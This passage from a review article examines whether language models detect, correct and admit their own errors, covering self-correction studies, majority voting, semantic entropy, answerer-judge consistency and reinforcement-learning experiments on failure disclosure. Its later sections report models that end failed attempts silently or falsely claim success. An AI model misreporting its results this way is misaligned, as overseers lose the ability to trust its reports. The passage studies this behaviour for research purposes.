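| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% |

GPT-3.5 flagged eight times the share of its errors that Claude did, but it fixed slightly fewer. Li concludes that detection and correction are "largely independent capabilities".

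The flagging rates do not measure detection, however, because Li reports verdicts only on wrong solutions. Suppose that GPT-3.5 also rejected 80% of its right solutions. Its sensitivity would be:

d' = z(0.815) − z(0.80) = 0.897 − 0.842 = 0.055

This is almost no ability to tell wrong solutions from right ones. If Claude rejected only 1% of its right solutions, its d' would be about 1.05, so it would be a much better detector even though it flags only a tenth of its errors. Both false-alarm rates are invented, but they are consistent with the table. The comparison shows that how readily a model calls its work wrong is a poor guide to how often it will fix it.

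The results also do not establish a crossover. GPT-3.5 and Claude differ in correction by only 2.3 percentage points, well within the margin of error. Both models were already old at the time of the study, and three models are too few to show that two abilities vary independently.

Claude flagged 15 errors and fixed 43, so it must have fixed at least 28 errors in solutions that it had judged correct when asked directly. The instruction to check each step may have made Claude solve the problem again, as Li also suggests, so these fixes are not necessarily correction without detection. The same is true of the endorsed errors that Gemma went on to correct. Claude's repair rate reached 60.8% with up to three rounds of checking and solving, but every solution in this test began wrong, so repeated attempts could only help.

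Li reports that hints about an error's location made all three models worse, which seems to conflict with the results for PaLM 2. But the models produced these hints themselves, and a hint that points to the wrong step may do more harm than no hint. DeepSeek, however, improved with its own hints, from five repairs to eight, although both numbers are too small to mean much.

DeepSeek's 30 errors are also a weak basis for what Li calls the "accuracy-correction paradox", the finding that the most accurate model fixed the smallest share of its errors. DeepSeek repaired 16.7% of its errors, with a confidence interval from 6% to 35%, which includes the rates of both other models. Li's proposed explanation is still reasonable. A strong model makes few calculation slips, so a larger share of its remaining errors come from misreading the problem or choosing the wrong approach, which are harder to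 fix. The error types fit this explanation, but the models classified their own errors, and a model that has misread a problem is unlikely to recognise that it did.

### Producing a better answer

Even reliable detection might not improve a model's answers. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) gave five models 709 multiple-choice questions from the MalAlgoQA dataset. Each question shows a possibly wrong answer to a maths problem, and the model has to choose which of four explanations best accounts for it. Each model then saw its choice and reasons again and could keep or change the choice. The prompt attributed the choice to "another annotator", so the model wasn't told that the choice was its own.

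The models revised wrong answers between 3 and 21 times as often as right ones, which is good evidence that they detected errors. Yet their accuracy hardly changed: the largest gain was half a percentage point, and the largest loss was 1.4 points. For four of the five models, seeing the first answer made no significant difference compared with answering the question again without it. The fifth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did slightly worse when it saw its first answer.

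The two findings are compatible because a model has more right answers than wrong ones to begin with. On a multiple-choice question, changing a right answer always makes it wrong, while changing a wrong answer only sometimes makes it right. If A is the model's accuracy and s is the share of changed wrong answers that become right, reviewing improves accuracy only if the model revises wrong answers more often than right ones by a factor greater than:

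A / [(1 − A) × s]

A model that picks at random among the other three options has an s of one third. If its accuracy is 75%, like that of the weakest model in this test, it must revise wrong answers more than 9 times as often as right ones to improve its accuracy. At 94.8%, the accuracy of the strongest model, it must revise them about 55 times as often. A model that revises wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones can therefore be detecting real errors without becoming more accurate.

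Tao and colleagues measured repair separately from detection by telling each model whether its first answer was right or wrong, without revealing the correct answer. A model that ruled out its rejected answer and guessed among the rest would fix 33.3% of its errors.

| Model | Accuracy at first | Errors fixed with this signal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 77.6% | 16.8% |
| Mistral Large | 75.0% | 17.1% |
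| GPT-4o | 80.1% | 33.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.9% | 37.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 94.8% | 41.3% |
| Guessing among the other three options | | 33.3% |

Even with a perfect signal of which answers were wrong, every model failed to fix most of them, and two models did worse than guessing. These two may have repeated the rejected answer or moved to another tempting one. The comparison with guessing is a little unfair to the models, because it covers only questions they had already failed, which probably have especially attractive wrong options. Even so, better detection would not fix this failure. The signal improved overall accuracy partly by getting the models to keep at least 97% of their right answers.

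The size of the obstacle varies with the task. When the same models rated film reviews from 1 to 10, they revised wrong ratings about as often as right ones, and their ratings got worse. The prompt asked them to agree or disagree, and a more neutral one reduced the decline. People who took the same tests improved on average. The newer models GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 lost 0.4 and 1.1 points on the MalAlgoQA questions after reviewing their answers.

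Tao and colleagues' general explanation is too broad. They argue that a model that only rereads its own answer gains no new information about the correct one, so its revision is a second draw from the same distribution of answers. But a model can extract more from a question by working on it for longer. Without outside information, Gemma on trivia and Llama 3 8B on school maths both gave more accurate second answers. Tao and colleagues' own results also include an exception, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet did significantly better on questions about the order of events when it reviewed its answer (54.8%) than when it answered afresh (53.0%).

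In their arithmetic experiment, Sun and colleagues used a probe to detect and locate errors in Gemma 2 2B's solutions to word problems. The probe flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 right ones. After each flagged step, the researchers added a message such as "That step looks suspicious" and had the model redo the calculation. At best, the model corrected 21 of the 178 wrong steps (11.8%). More forceful or detailed messages produced fewer corrections.

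The error had been detected and located, and some information about the right answer was readable, yet the model still repeated its mistake or made a new one nearly nine times in ten. The faulty calculation remained in the context during the second attempt, whereas Tyen and colleagues removed it and required a different step. This may partly explain their higher success rate, but the models and tasks differed too much for a direct comparison.

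*MatSciBench* (2025) shows several of these obstacles together. It had five models without extended reasoning review their answers to materials science questions. The models changed 342 right answers to wrong ones and corrected 233 wrong ones. In 69.6% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the main cause was that the model found a problem that wasn't there. Among wrong answers that stayed wrong, 56.1% were left unchanged, 28.1% became a different wrong answer, and in 9.8% the model identified the wrong problem.

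The unchanged answers are the hardest to interpret. The model may have missed the error, or noticed something wrong and found no alternative. The 28.1% are clearer because the model tried something else and failed. *MatSciBench* points out that checking a technical solution often takes nearly the same knowledge as solving the problem. To that extent, failures of detection and repair have a common cause and should occur together, even if the two steps are distinct.

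### Models that backtrack while they reason

Reasoning models start repairs much more readily. Tsui found that their blind spot was small, and sometimes negative, meaning that they handled errors in their own text slightly better than errors in a user's message. Averaged over the three sets of problems with planted errors, DeepSeek V3 reached the right answer 56.7% of the time. Adding "Wait" raised this to 90.2%, about the same as the 90.8% that the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 reached without it. At least on planted errors, much of the advantage of reasoning models seems to be that they start repairs without such a prompt.

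Frequent backtracking doesn't guarantee a successful repair. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) examined 6,000 solutions that Qwen3 8B had written to 60 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and compared when and how often the model reversed course in correct and incorrect solutions. Early, isolated reversals often appeared in correct solutions, while late, clustered reversals were more typical of reasoning that had stopped making progress. This pattern is consistent with a model repeatedly starting repairs without reaching a better answer. But difficult problems may cause both the clusters and the failures, in which case stopping the model earlier would save time without making it more accurate.

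*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a more favourable result for models that reason through repeated internal steps instead of written text. It tracked which of four options the model favoured at each step. It counted a backtrack when one option led for at least three steps, another then led for at least three, and the model finally chose the second. The model backtracked on 32% of questions and was more accurate on those than on the rest.

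In 72% of the backtracks, the abandoned option was the wrong answer whose wording most resembled the question. At most 28% can therefore have abandoned a right answer, while 52% ended on one, so backtracking corrected more answers than it spoiled. The study calls this "directed error correction", but the model may equally be weighing the options in a single process, in which superficial resemblance counts early and meaning counts later. The leading answer would then change without the model separately detecting that the first one was wrong.

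## Whether consistent answers show that a model knows its errors

Asking a model to review its answer in effect produces a second answer to compare with the first. A simpler approach is to ask the same question many times and compare the answers. Agreement among them does not directly show that the model knows the answer, nor does disagreement directly show that it has some sense of being wrong, because agreement is a property of a set of answers and detecting an error means judging one of them.

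### Voting among repeated samples

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, turned agreement into a method for choosing answers, and they call the method itself "self-consistency". They first show the model a few worked examples so that it writes out its reasoning. They then sample many solutions to the same question and extract the final answer from each. The method returns the most frequent answer, which is the value of a that maximises:

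votes(a) = Σ 1(aᵢ = a)

Here aᵢ is the answer in sample i, and 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't.

Suppose a model is sampled ten times on 17 × 24 and answers 408 six times, 398 twice, and 418 and 388 once each. A majority vote returns 408, which is right even though four of the samples were wrong. If the model instead makes the same slip nearly every time, answering 398 nine times and 408 once, the vote returns 398, with a larger majority than the right answer had in the first case.

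Voting therefore makes the model's most likely answer even more likely to be chosen. If the model gives only two different answers and each independent sample has a 60% chance of being right, the majority of 11 samples is right about 75% of the time. If each sample has a 40% chance, the majority is right only about 25% of the time.

On the tasks that Wang and colleagues chose, the most common answer was right often enough for voting to help a lot. Voting over 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B on school maths problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. On another question, PaLM's single most probable response was that Albany, Georgia, is the most populous Albany in the United States, but sampled solutions mentioned Albany, New York, and gave the right answer.

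The model never judges its own answer. A short program counts the votes, and no sample has access to the others. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the length-adjusted probability PaLM assigned to the solution, and accuracy was practically the same (74.1%). The weights were nearly equal for all the solutions, which they took to mean that the model cannot tell its right solutions from its wrong ones well. Voting can therefore replace many wrong answers with right ones even when the model detects few or none of its errors.

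When the most common answer was right, a larger share of the samples agreed with it. Wang and colleagues suggest that this gives the model some ability to "know when it doesn't know". But that ability belongs to the model together with the separate program that counts the answers, since it appears only after the program has compared the samples.

### Disagreement as an error detector

*Semantic entropy* uses the same idea to flag errors instead of choosing answers. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it in a paper in *Nature* in 2024. The method samples several answers and groups those with the same meaning, so that "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" count as one. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. In its simplest form, the score is:

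H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

where p is the share of answers in each group. The score is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing, and it rises as they scatter.

The ten samples in which most answers are 408 have an entropy of 1.57, and the ten in which most are 398 have an entropy of 0.47. A detector that flags entropy above 1 would therefore flag the right answer, 408, and pass the wrong one, 398.

In the University of Oxford's (2024) announcement of the paper, Farquhar acknowledged that the method won't catch an error that a model makes consistently. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a post by OATML, the Oxford research group behind the paper, adds that "hallucination" is now used for almost every kind of error, and that there is no reason to expect one mechanism to cause them all. Semantic entropy is meant to detect confabulations, which are arbitrary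 answers that change from one sample to the next.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the errors that repeated sampling misses. They counted a model's most probable answer as a *self-consistent error* if it was wrong and 15 randomly sampled answers to the same question all had the same meaning as it. They compared nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 billion to 72 billion weights, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. A larger share of their errors were therefore ones that repeated sampling cannot expose. These models are now old, and the trend may not hold for current ones.

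Tan and colleagues then tested several detectors on four models. The table gives the range of AUROC scores across the models and both sets of questions. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Average token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
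| Probe trained on the other set of questions | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| The same probe plus one on another model | 0.79–0.88 | 0.89–0.95 |

Semantic entropy fails here almost entirely by definition. Tan and colleagues selected errors on which all the samples agreed, so their entropy had to be close to zero, as low as that of the most consistent right answers. The other results are more informative. When the researchers asked the models directly and used the probability of the reply "True" as a score, the score still separated some of these errors from right answers. The probes did better still, so the activations carry some sign of error even when every sample gives the same wrong answer.

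To improve on this, Tan and colleagues had a second model process the first model's answer, trained a probe on the second model's activations, and took a weighted average of the two probes' scores. This helped because the models often did not share self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen 2.5 14B made a self-consistent one.

Some of the improvement comes from using a more capable model. For Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to the science questions, the best weighting with the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen gave no weight to the smaller model's activations. But a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters also raised the AUROC, from 0.825 to 0.845, so a different model can help even if it isn't better.

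A second model catches fewer of the first model's errors when both have the same gaps in knowledge. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) compared GPT-5.4 with Gemini 3 Flash on past closing prices of the S&P 500 share index in *The Future of Facts*. Both models were more than 90% accurate, but they failed on the same questions more than twice as often as chance would predict.

### Agreement across rewordings

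A model that gives the same answer every time it is asked a question may still change its answer when the question is reworded. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on paraphrased questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the paraphrases, and two automatic checks removed any that changed the meaning. The models always chose the most probable next word, so sampling could not cause any of the variation.

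Rewording the questions usually changed average accuracy by less than five percentage points, but results on individual questions were much less stable. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% with the original wording and 38.4% when scored by the most common result across wordings. The two scores were close because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. The original result differed from the most common one on 13.9% of questions, and on 29.7% at least one wording gave a conflicting result.

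These figures compare grades rather than the answers themselves. Each factual response was graded correct, incorrect or not attempted, so two different wrong answers to the same question count as agreement, while a wrong answer to one wording and "I don't know" to another count as conflict. Some of the instability may also come from paraphrases that changed the question. Human annotators agreed that 92% to 98% of the paraphrases, depending on the benchmark, asked exactly the same thing as the original.

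Faghih and colleagues also found that after failing a question, models often got at least one rewording of it right, in some cases often enough to add 30 percentage points to accuracy. They interpret this as knowledge that the models have but retrieve unreliably. That is plausible, though a model with several attempts will also get some questions right by luck. The result does not suggest that a model can tell which of its answers is right.

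A further experiment supports this caution. The researchers had seven models write their own paraphrases before answering. Six gave more correct answers, but most of those six also gave many more wrong ones. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, because it declined to answer far less often. There is little sign that it had become better at recognising what it knew. GPT-4.1 improved more clearly, as its correct answers rose by 2.4 percentage points with almost no change in wrong ones.

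### When the answerer and the judge agree

Agreement between a model's answers and its verdicts on them looks more like self-knowledge, because the model does assess a particular answer. In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "What is 7 + 8?" with 15 but then called "7 + 8 = 15" false. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) used this example to introduce *generator-validator consistency*, the rate at which a model's verdicts match its answers.

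Counting how often a model approves its own answers would give a perfect score to a model that approves everything. For some tasks, Li and colleagues therefore asked the model for a right answer and a deliberately wrong one, then checked whether it accepted the first and rejected the second. For other tasks, the model chose between two options in random order. Chance performance is 50% in both designs. The version of GPT-4 available at the time averaged 75.8%, with scores ranging from 52.0% on a task with conflicting instructions to 95.3% on trivia.

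On trivia, answers on which the two roles agreed were right more often than the others. But as Li and colleagues point out, a model can be consistent when both roles are mistaken. If A is the model's accuracy, F the share of right answers that the judge rejects and H the share of wrong answers it rejects, the judge approves this share of the model's ordinary answers:

agreement = A × (1 − F) + (1 − A) × (1 − H)

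The first term covers answers on which both roles are right, and the second covers the mistakes they share. In the trivia experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma was 75.5% accurate and rejected about 1.5% of its right answers and 31% of its wrong ones. Its agreement was therefore about 91%, with 74 percentage points from right answers and 17 from shared mistakes, which means that nearly a fifth of the answers it approved were wrong.

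If Gemma had caught every error and never rejected a right answer, its agreement would have fallen to 75.5%. A high agreement score can therefore mean either that a model makes few errors or that it misses most of them. Enforcing agreement could make a system worse by removing the disagreements that expose its errors.

A model's answers and its judgments can also differ without either being wrong. A model asked to name a fruit may be far more likely to produce "apple" than "quince", but a good judge should accept both. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) therefore corrects the answerer's scores for how common each response is before comparing them with the judge's scores.

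Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, measured agreement between the producer and judge roles in ten more recent models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They asked each model to produce something with a stated property, then asked it in a new prompt whether the result had that property. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the six-yard line in a soccer stadium as an example and listed its attributes, such as being clearly marked. When asked to judge the example, it answered that the line did not have all of those attributes.

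Mancoridis and Hitzig corrected the scores for chance, so that 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect agreement:

corrected agreement = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

On six tests of examples and attributes, the average score across models ranged from 0.60 to 0.91, so even current models fairly often reject what they have just produced. Individual scores are much less certain, because the 3,951 trials were spread across ten models and a dozen tests.

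The study's main finding is that more self-consistent models repeated more clinical mistakes, after controlling for their accuracy on medical exam questions. Mancoridis and Hitzig used a collection of mistakes that language models had made on realistic clinical cases and that physicians had confirmed. They estimated from a fitted statistical model that going from chance-level to perfect self-consistency would multiply the odds of repeating a mistake by about three.

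This does not mean that consistency causes mistakes. The pattern appeared across only ten models, and within a single model, consistency on a medical concept did not predict mistakes on that concept. The association also weakened considerably when the researchers left out one test, which checks whether a model will approve a correct answer that it supported with incomplete reasoning. Many of the clinical mistakes are similar omissions, such as a missing safety warning, so the common factor may be a tolerance for incomplete answers. Mancoridis and Hitzig also acknowledge that they could not fully separate consistency from a general tendency to say yes, which again depends on the judge's threshold.

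### Why the two roles come apart

Davidson and colleagues traced disagreement between a model's answers and its judgments to the way models learn facts. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the name of a drug that cures a made-up disease. During training, they tested whether each model could state a fact when asked and whether it could judge statements about it.

The models learned to judge the facts before they could state them. At some stages they judged statements well above chance but almost never produced the right answer. When training moved on to unrelated facts, they lost the ability to state the old facts faster than the ability to judge them. A model in this condition could reject its own wrong answer but be unable to replace it, which is one way a model can detect an error without correcting it.

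Large commercial models show a similar gap. GPT-5.4 could give the final score of basketball games from around 2013 only half of the time, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of altered ones, a d' of about 2.0. However, the researchers supplied the wrong scores, and a model may be worse at rejecting its own errors, as Gemma was on trivia.

The judge can also be too accepting. When Davidson and colleagues changed a fact in the training text, the models switched to the new answer but still accepted the old one. They call this a "multi-verse" state. The new text never stated that the old answer was wrong, so the models did not learn to reject it. A judge in this state would accept either answer, so its agreement with the answerer provides little information.

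GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 showed slight signs of the same problem on weekly music charts. They were less likely to reject a song that had held the stated position the week before or after than to reject another song from the top ten.

### Four combinations

Consistency across samples and awareness of error can combine in four ways. "Aware" here means only that the model, when acting as a judge, distinguishes its wrong answer from a right one. It doesn't imply conscious experience. The table gives invented examples of a model that wrongly favours Sydney as the capital of Australia.

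| | Aware of the error | Unaware of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Answers Sydney ten times out of ten, then rejects Sydney and accepts Canberra as judge | Answers Sydney ten times out of ten, then accepts it as judge |
| Inconsistent | Answers Sydney six times and Canberra four times, then rejects Sydney and accepts Canberra as judge | Answers Sydney six times and Canberra four times, then accepts both as judge |

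Errors that a model repeats consistently without recognizing them are well documented. When Tan and colleagues asked Qwen 2.5 14B directly, it could barely tell its self-consistent errors from its right answers on the science questions (AUROC 0.53).

The evidence that models are aware of some of their consistent errors is less direct. On trivia, the same test gave 0.75 for both Qwen 2.5 7B and a Mistral model, so these models scored many of their self-consistent errors as less likely to be true than their right answers. But Tan and colleagues report scores rather than verdicts, and a model can give an answer a lower score without rejecting it. Gemma did explicitly reject some of its wrong trivia answers, but Kumaran and colleagues recorded only its most probable answer to each question, so it is unclear how many of those errors it would have repeated in every sample. Orgad and colleagues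 found that models can encode the right answer while consistently giving a wrong one, but this does not settle whether the models are aware of these errors, because a model may not use the encoded answer when it acts as a judge.

Models recognise errors they make inconsistently more often than self-consistent errors. Asking models directly gave AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.85 on the inconsistent errors, which was 0.09 to 0.15 higher than on the same model's self-consistent errors in every comparison.

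The closest match for inconsistent and unaware errors is the multi-verse state, in which a model accepts two incompatible answers. However, the inconsistency is in the judge's verdicts, because the models had almost stopped giving the old answer themselves. If GPT-5.4's verdicts on a right and a wrong score for the same basketball game are independent, its acceptance rates imply that it would accept both about 10% of the time. In a related case, Yang and Jia's experiments found that disagreement among five samples barely predicted whether Llama would retract an answer.

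Inconsistency and awareness of error tend to occur together, but either can occur without the other. The link does not have to come from a single ability, since partial knowledge may produce both. A model that has partly learned that Canberra is Australia's capital will sometimes answer Canberra and sometimes Sydney, so its samples disagree. The same partial knowledge can lead it to reject Sydney when it judges that answer.

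## What happens to the other abilities when one is trained

Two abilities can improve or decline together only because both depend on what a model knows. Researchers can test whether they share more than that by training one and checking whether the other changes too.

### How far a trained skill carries over

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, applied this test to two ways of expressing confidence. In one task, GPT-4.1 mini or Llama 3.1 70B answered a question and gave its confidence as a number. In the other, the model saw two questions and chose the one it rated itself more likely to answer correctly. To make training examples, the researchers sampled several answers to each question, measured how much they agreed, and calculated how often answers with that level of agreement were right.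 They then fine-tuned the models to state that figure with a single answer, or to pick the question with the higher agreement.

On school maths, the average gap between GPT-4.1 mini's stated confidence and its accuracy fell from 75 percentage points to 4 after training. Its confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better, with the AUROC rising from 0.53 to 0.76. Its accuracy hardly changed, as expected, because the training used the model's own most common answers, whether right or wrong. A model can therefore get better at judging answers without getting better at producing them.

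Training on either confidence task did not reliably improve the other, while training on both brought broader gains. The two tasks probably don't draw on separate abilities, since a model could compare two questions by estimating its confidence in each. More likely, fine-tuning mainly taught the model to express its confidence in a particular format. The model also compared the questions before answering them, so it may have used somewhat different information. A lack of transfer is weak evidence of separate abilities when the two tasks also differ in format or timing.

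Transfer to new subjects can be easier. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a model's confidence on mathematics alone and found that its confidence also improved on the factual questions of SimpleQA, few of which it could answer. The study concludes that calibration is a skill independent of factual knowledge. The trained model also compared well with others on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, a measure that depends much less on accuracy. Good calibration alone would not support the conclusion, because a model that is nearly always wrong can achieve it by giving every answer low confidence.

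### Rewarding success and leaving admission alone

Reinforcement learning on maths or code often rewards only right answers. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects whether models disclose their failures. Their main task was Countdown, a game whose answers a program can check exactly. The model must reach a target by combining four numbers with addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, using each number exactly once.

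The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 865 correct solutions and 135 failure reports. Each report ended a real search for a solution to a puzzle whose target was unreachable. They then gave the model 300 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct solutions. They ran this second stage 20 times from the same starting model, varying only the random seed, which sets the order of the puzzles and the sampling of responses.

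The 20 models ended with solve rates between 34.0% and 49.0%, but they disclosed between 25.7% and 90.3% of their failures. The standard deviation of disclosure was 3.9 times that of the solve rate. Average disclosure fell slightly, from 67.7% to 62.8%, with ten runs ending above the starting rate and ten below it. Someone who trained only one model could have concluded that rewarding success makes models more or less candid, depending on the run.

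Across the 20 runs, solving and disclosure were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). With so few runs, and so little variation in solving, a moderate relationship could still exist.

Feng and colleagues counted admissions with a program that searched the failed responses for phrases such as "unable to find", "closest" and "give up". They fixed the list of phrases before the runs. The program agreed with a person's labels on 80 of 97 responses, and all 17 disagreements were admissions that the program missed. Some of the spread in disclosure is therefore a difference in wording. With the broadest set of detectors, the standard deviation of disclosure fell from 0.185 to 0.113, still more than twice that of solving. Wording mattered more in some other cases, such as a longer run with Gemma 2 9B, where the phrase list found admissions in 0.4% of failures and a broader detector found them in 88.6%.

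Models that did not disclose a failure either ended without comment or claimed success. In one example, the model worked out that 18 − 5 − 3 makes the target of 10, claimed success, and then submitted 18 − 5 − 3 + 5, which makes 15. Models falsely claimed success in 9% to 28% of failures, depending on the run. These claims may come from faulty checking as easily as from reluctance to admit failure.

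Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with other models and with a task that asks for the shortest path through a grid.

| Model and task | Runs | Solve rate | Failures disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 20 | 34–49% | 26–90% |
| OLMo 2 1B, Countdown | 20 | 38–49% | 7–90% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, shortest path | 20 | 46–61% | 0–99% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 19 | 15–56% | 0–77% |
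| Qwen 2.5 32B, Countdown | 8 | 30–62% | 6–63% |

The 32B model had no training on failure reports and disclosed failures because it was prompted to. The wide range in its results suggests that disclosure can be unstable even when a model hasn't first been taught to give a particular report. But the solve rates of the two largest models also varied a lot, so these two models are weaker evidence that disclosure is unstable while ability is not.

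The instability did not appear in every model. Three runs of Gemma 2 2B did not show the same wide spread. Across three runs, Phi-4 disclosed failures at a uniformly high rate, while its solve rate varied substantially. This pattern is roughly the reverse of Qwen 1.5B's, but three runs are too few to establish a double dissociation.

### How identical training runs come apart

Small rounding differences can lead to large differences between runs. In one experiment, Feng and colleagues kept the seed and the data the same and changed only how the computer divided each batch of 32 responses for processing. The division would make no difference in exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on the order of the calculations. Across six ways of dividing the batch, disclosure ranged from 18.6% to 84.8%, while the solve rate stayed between 32.7% and 46.3%. Repeating a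 run with the same division reproduced it exactly.

Runs can also diverge late in training. The researchers saved the complete state of a run at step 150 and restarted it ten times. The restarts used the same puzzles in the same order and differed only in the random sampling of later responses. By step 300, disclosure ranged from 11.2% to 88.0%. This was the widest range in eight such tests, four of which measured admissions and four a meaningless phrase. The median standard deviation was 0.10.

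Feng and colleagues attribute the divergence to the reward, which does not specify what a model should do after it fails. To test this explanation, they trained a model with "Thanks for the question" in a randomly chosen half of the examples. After reinforcement learning, the phrase appeared in 0% to 90% of responses. They then required the model to use the phrase when the prompt contained one visible marker and omit it when the prompt contained another. In 19 of 20 runs, the model still followed this rule perfectly at step 300.

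This result limits what the main experiment can show about whether disclosure and solving are separate abilities. Disclosure did not change in step with solving, but neither did thanking the user, which is not a form of self-knowledge. When training rewards only success, disclosure can drift whether or not it depends on the same internal signals as solving.

### Where a disclosure breaks off

Disclosure could drift at several stages. After a failed attempt, the model has to check its answer, reach a point where it can report the failure, begin the report and complete it. The probability of admission depends on the probability of each stage, and Feng and colleagues found that the weak stage varied with the task. When models had to fill in a four-by-four grid of numbers, they rarely made a sound check or concluded that the grid was wrong until the researchers added examples of checking to the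 training data.

In Countdown, the difficulty came later. Models nearly always reached the end of the attempt, where a report could begin (median probability 95.2%), but differed widely in whether they then admitted failure. Feng and colleagues cut failed responses off at this point and let the models continue. Average admission rose from 71.0% to 76.1% with nothing added, and to 83.0% with a paragraph break added. Admission rates also varied less across runs, with the standard deviation falling from 0.156 without intervention to 0.069 with the break.

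The break probably worked because the failure reports in the training examples began with a new paragraph. Feng and colleagues also tried adding a message that a verifier had found the attempt incorrect. This raised admission by 2.6 points over the break alone, which was not statistically significant, and it did not make the runs more consistent. Supplying the first two words of a failure report raised admission by 14.1 points over the break alone.

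If the silent models had merely failed to notice their errors, telling them about the errors should have helped more. This suggests that their main difficulty was starting the report. It does not prove this, because a model may ignore an inserted message even if it would have acted on the same verdict had it reached that verdict itself. Feng and colleagues therefore leave open whether a silent model had recognised its failure.

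These interventions also used only failed attempts, so a paragraph break might make a model report failure after a correct solution too. The models themselves gave a paragraph break a probability of less than 0.1% at that point, so it is an unusual cue. The 7B models had learned to report failure within the same paragraph, so they would need a different cue. In two 7B runs with low disclosure, the models completed the admission in 97% and 100% of cases once the researchers supplied enough of its opening words.

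### Keeping disclosure stable

Rewarding admissions directly can increase them, but only while the model still produces some for the reward to reinforce. Feng and colleagues therefore tried to preserve the habit that the starting model already had. They added a penalty for drifting away from that model, which applied to each token of a failed but properly formatted response:

penalty = β × (eʳ − r − 1), where r = ln(p_start / p_now)

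Here p_start and p_now are the probabilities that the starting model and the current model assign to the token, and β, which is 0.04 in this case, sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero if the probability has not changed, about 0.19β if it has doubled, and about 0.31β if it has halved.

In 20 runs with Qwen 1.5B, the penalty cut the standard deviation of disclosure from 0.189 to 0.089 and lowered the solve rate by 6 percentage points. Some of the added consistency came from slower learning, since models trained without the penalty were also more alike earlier in training. Their standard deviation was 0.139 when they solved about as many puzzles as the penalised models. On the shortest-path task, the penalty reduced the spread of disclosure by about 70% and the solve rate by about 8 percentage points.

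The results were better for the 7B model. With the penalty, the spread was 0.09 instead of 0.28, average disclosure was 80% instead of 32%, and the solve rate was 6.9 points higher. Silent endings fell from 21% of failures to 2%, and false claims of success fell from 27% to 14%. Feng and colleagues caution that this result comes from one model on one task and does not show that the penalty has no downside in larger models.

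Applying the penalty only to the final part of a failed response, or to the 16 tokens around the point where a report could begin, had no detectable effect. Applying it only to the failed reasoning before that point gave almost the full gain in consistency and reduced solving by about as much as the full penalty did. This suggests that disclosure is not a self-contained habit located in the closing words. But those words make up less than 5% of the tokens, so the penalty there may have been too weak.

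All these comparisons stop at 300 steps of training. Three Qwen 1.5B runs that continued to step 600 disclosed 0% to 4% of their failures according to the main detector, and 10% to 22% according to the broadest one. Five 7B runs still ranged from 0% to 92%. The instability at step 300 could therefore be a stage in a gradual loss of disclosure, at least in some models.

### Training a model to judge its own answers

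A model that does not disclose a failure may or may not have noticed it, so disclosure rates cannot show whether learning to solve problems also improves error detection. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. They used reinforcement learning to train three sizes of Qwen 2.5 on mathematics problems for 1,000 steps. They rewarded one version of each model for solving the problems and the other only for correctly judging whether its own answers were right. They gave the second version equal numbers of right and wrong answers to judge, so it could not do well by always giving the same verdict.

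In the table, accuracy and length (in tokens) are averages over six sets of mathematics problems. To measure the accuracy of verdicts, Chen and colleagues had the models judge solutions written by a different model, a 7B version of Qwen trained on the output of DeepSeek R1.

| Model | Trained on | Problems solved | Length | Correct verdicts before training | Correct verdicts after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
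| 1.5B | Solving | 20.2% | 1,604 | 45.6% | 46.0% |
| 1.5B | Judging | 21.7% | 1,227 | 45.6% | 62.3% |
| 3B | Solving | 28.5% | 3,273 | 59.8% | 55.2% |
| 3B | Judging | 29.5% | 1,936 | 59.8% | 65.7% |
| 7B | Solving | 38.9% | 4,458 | 64.5% | 68.8% |
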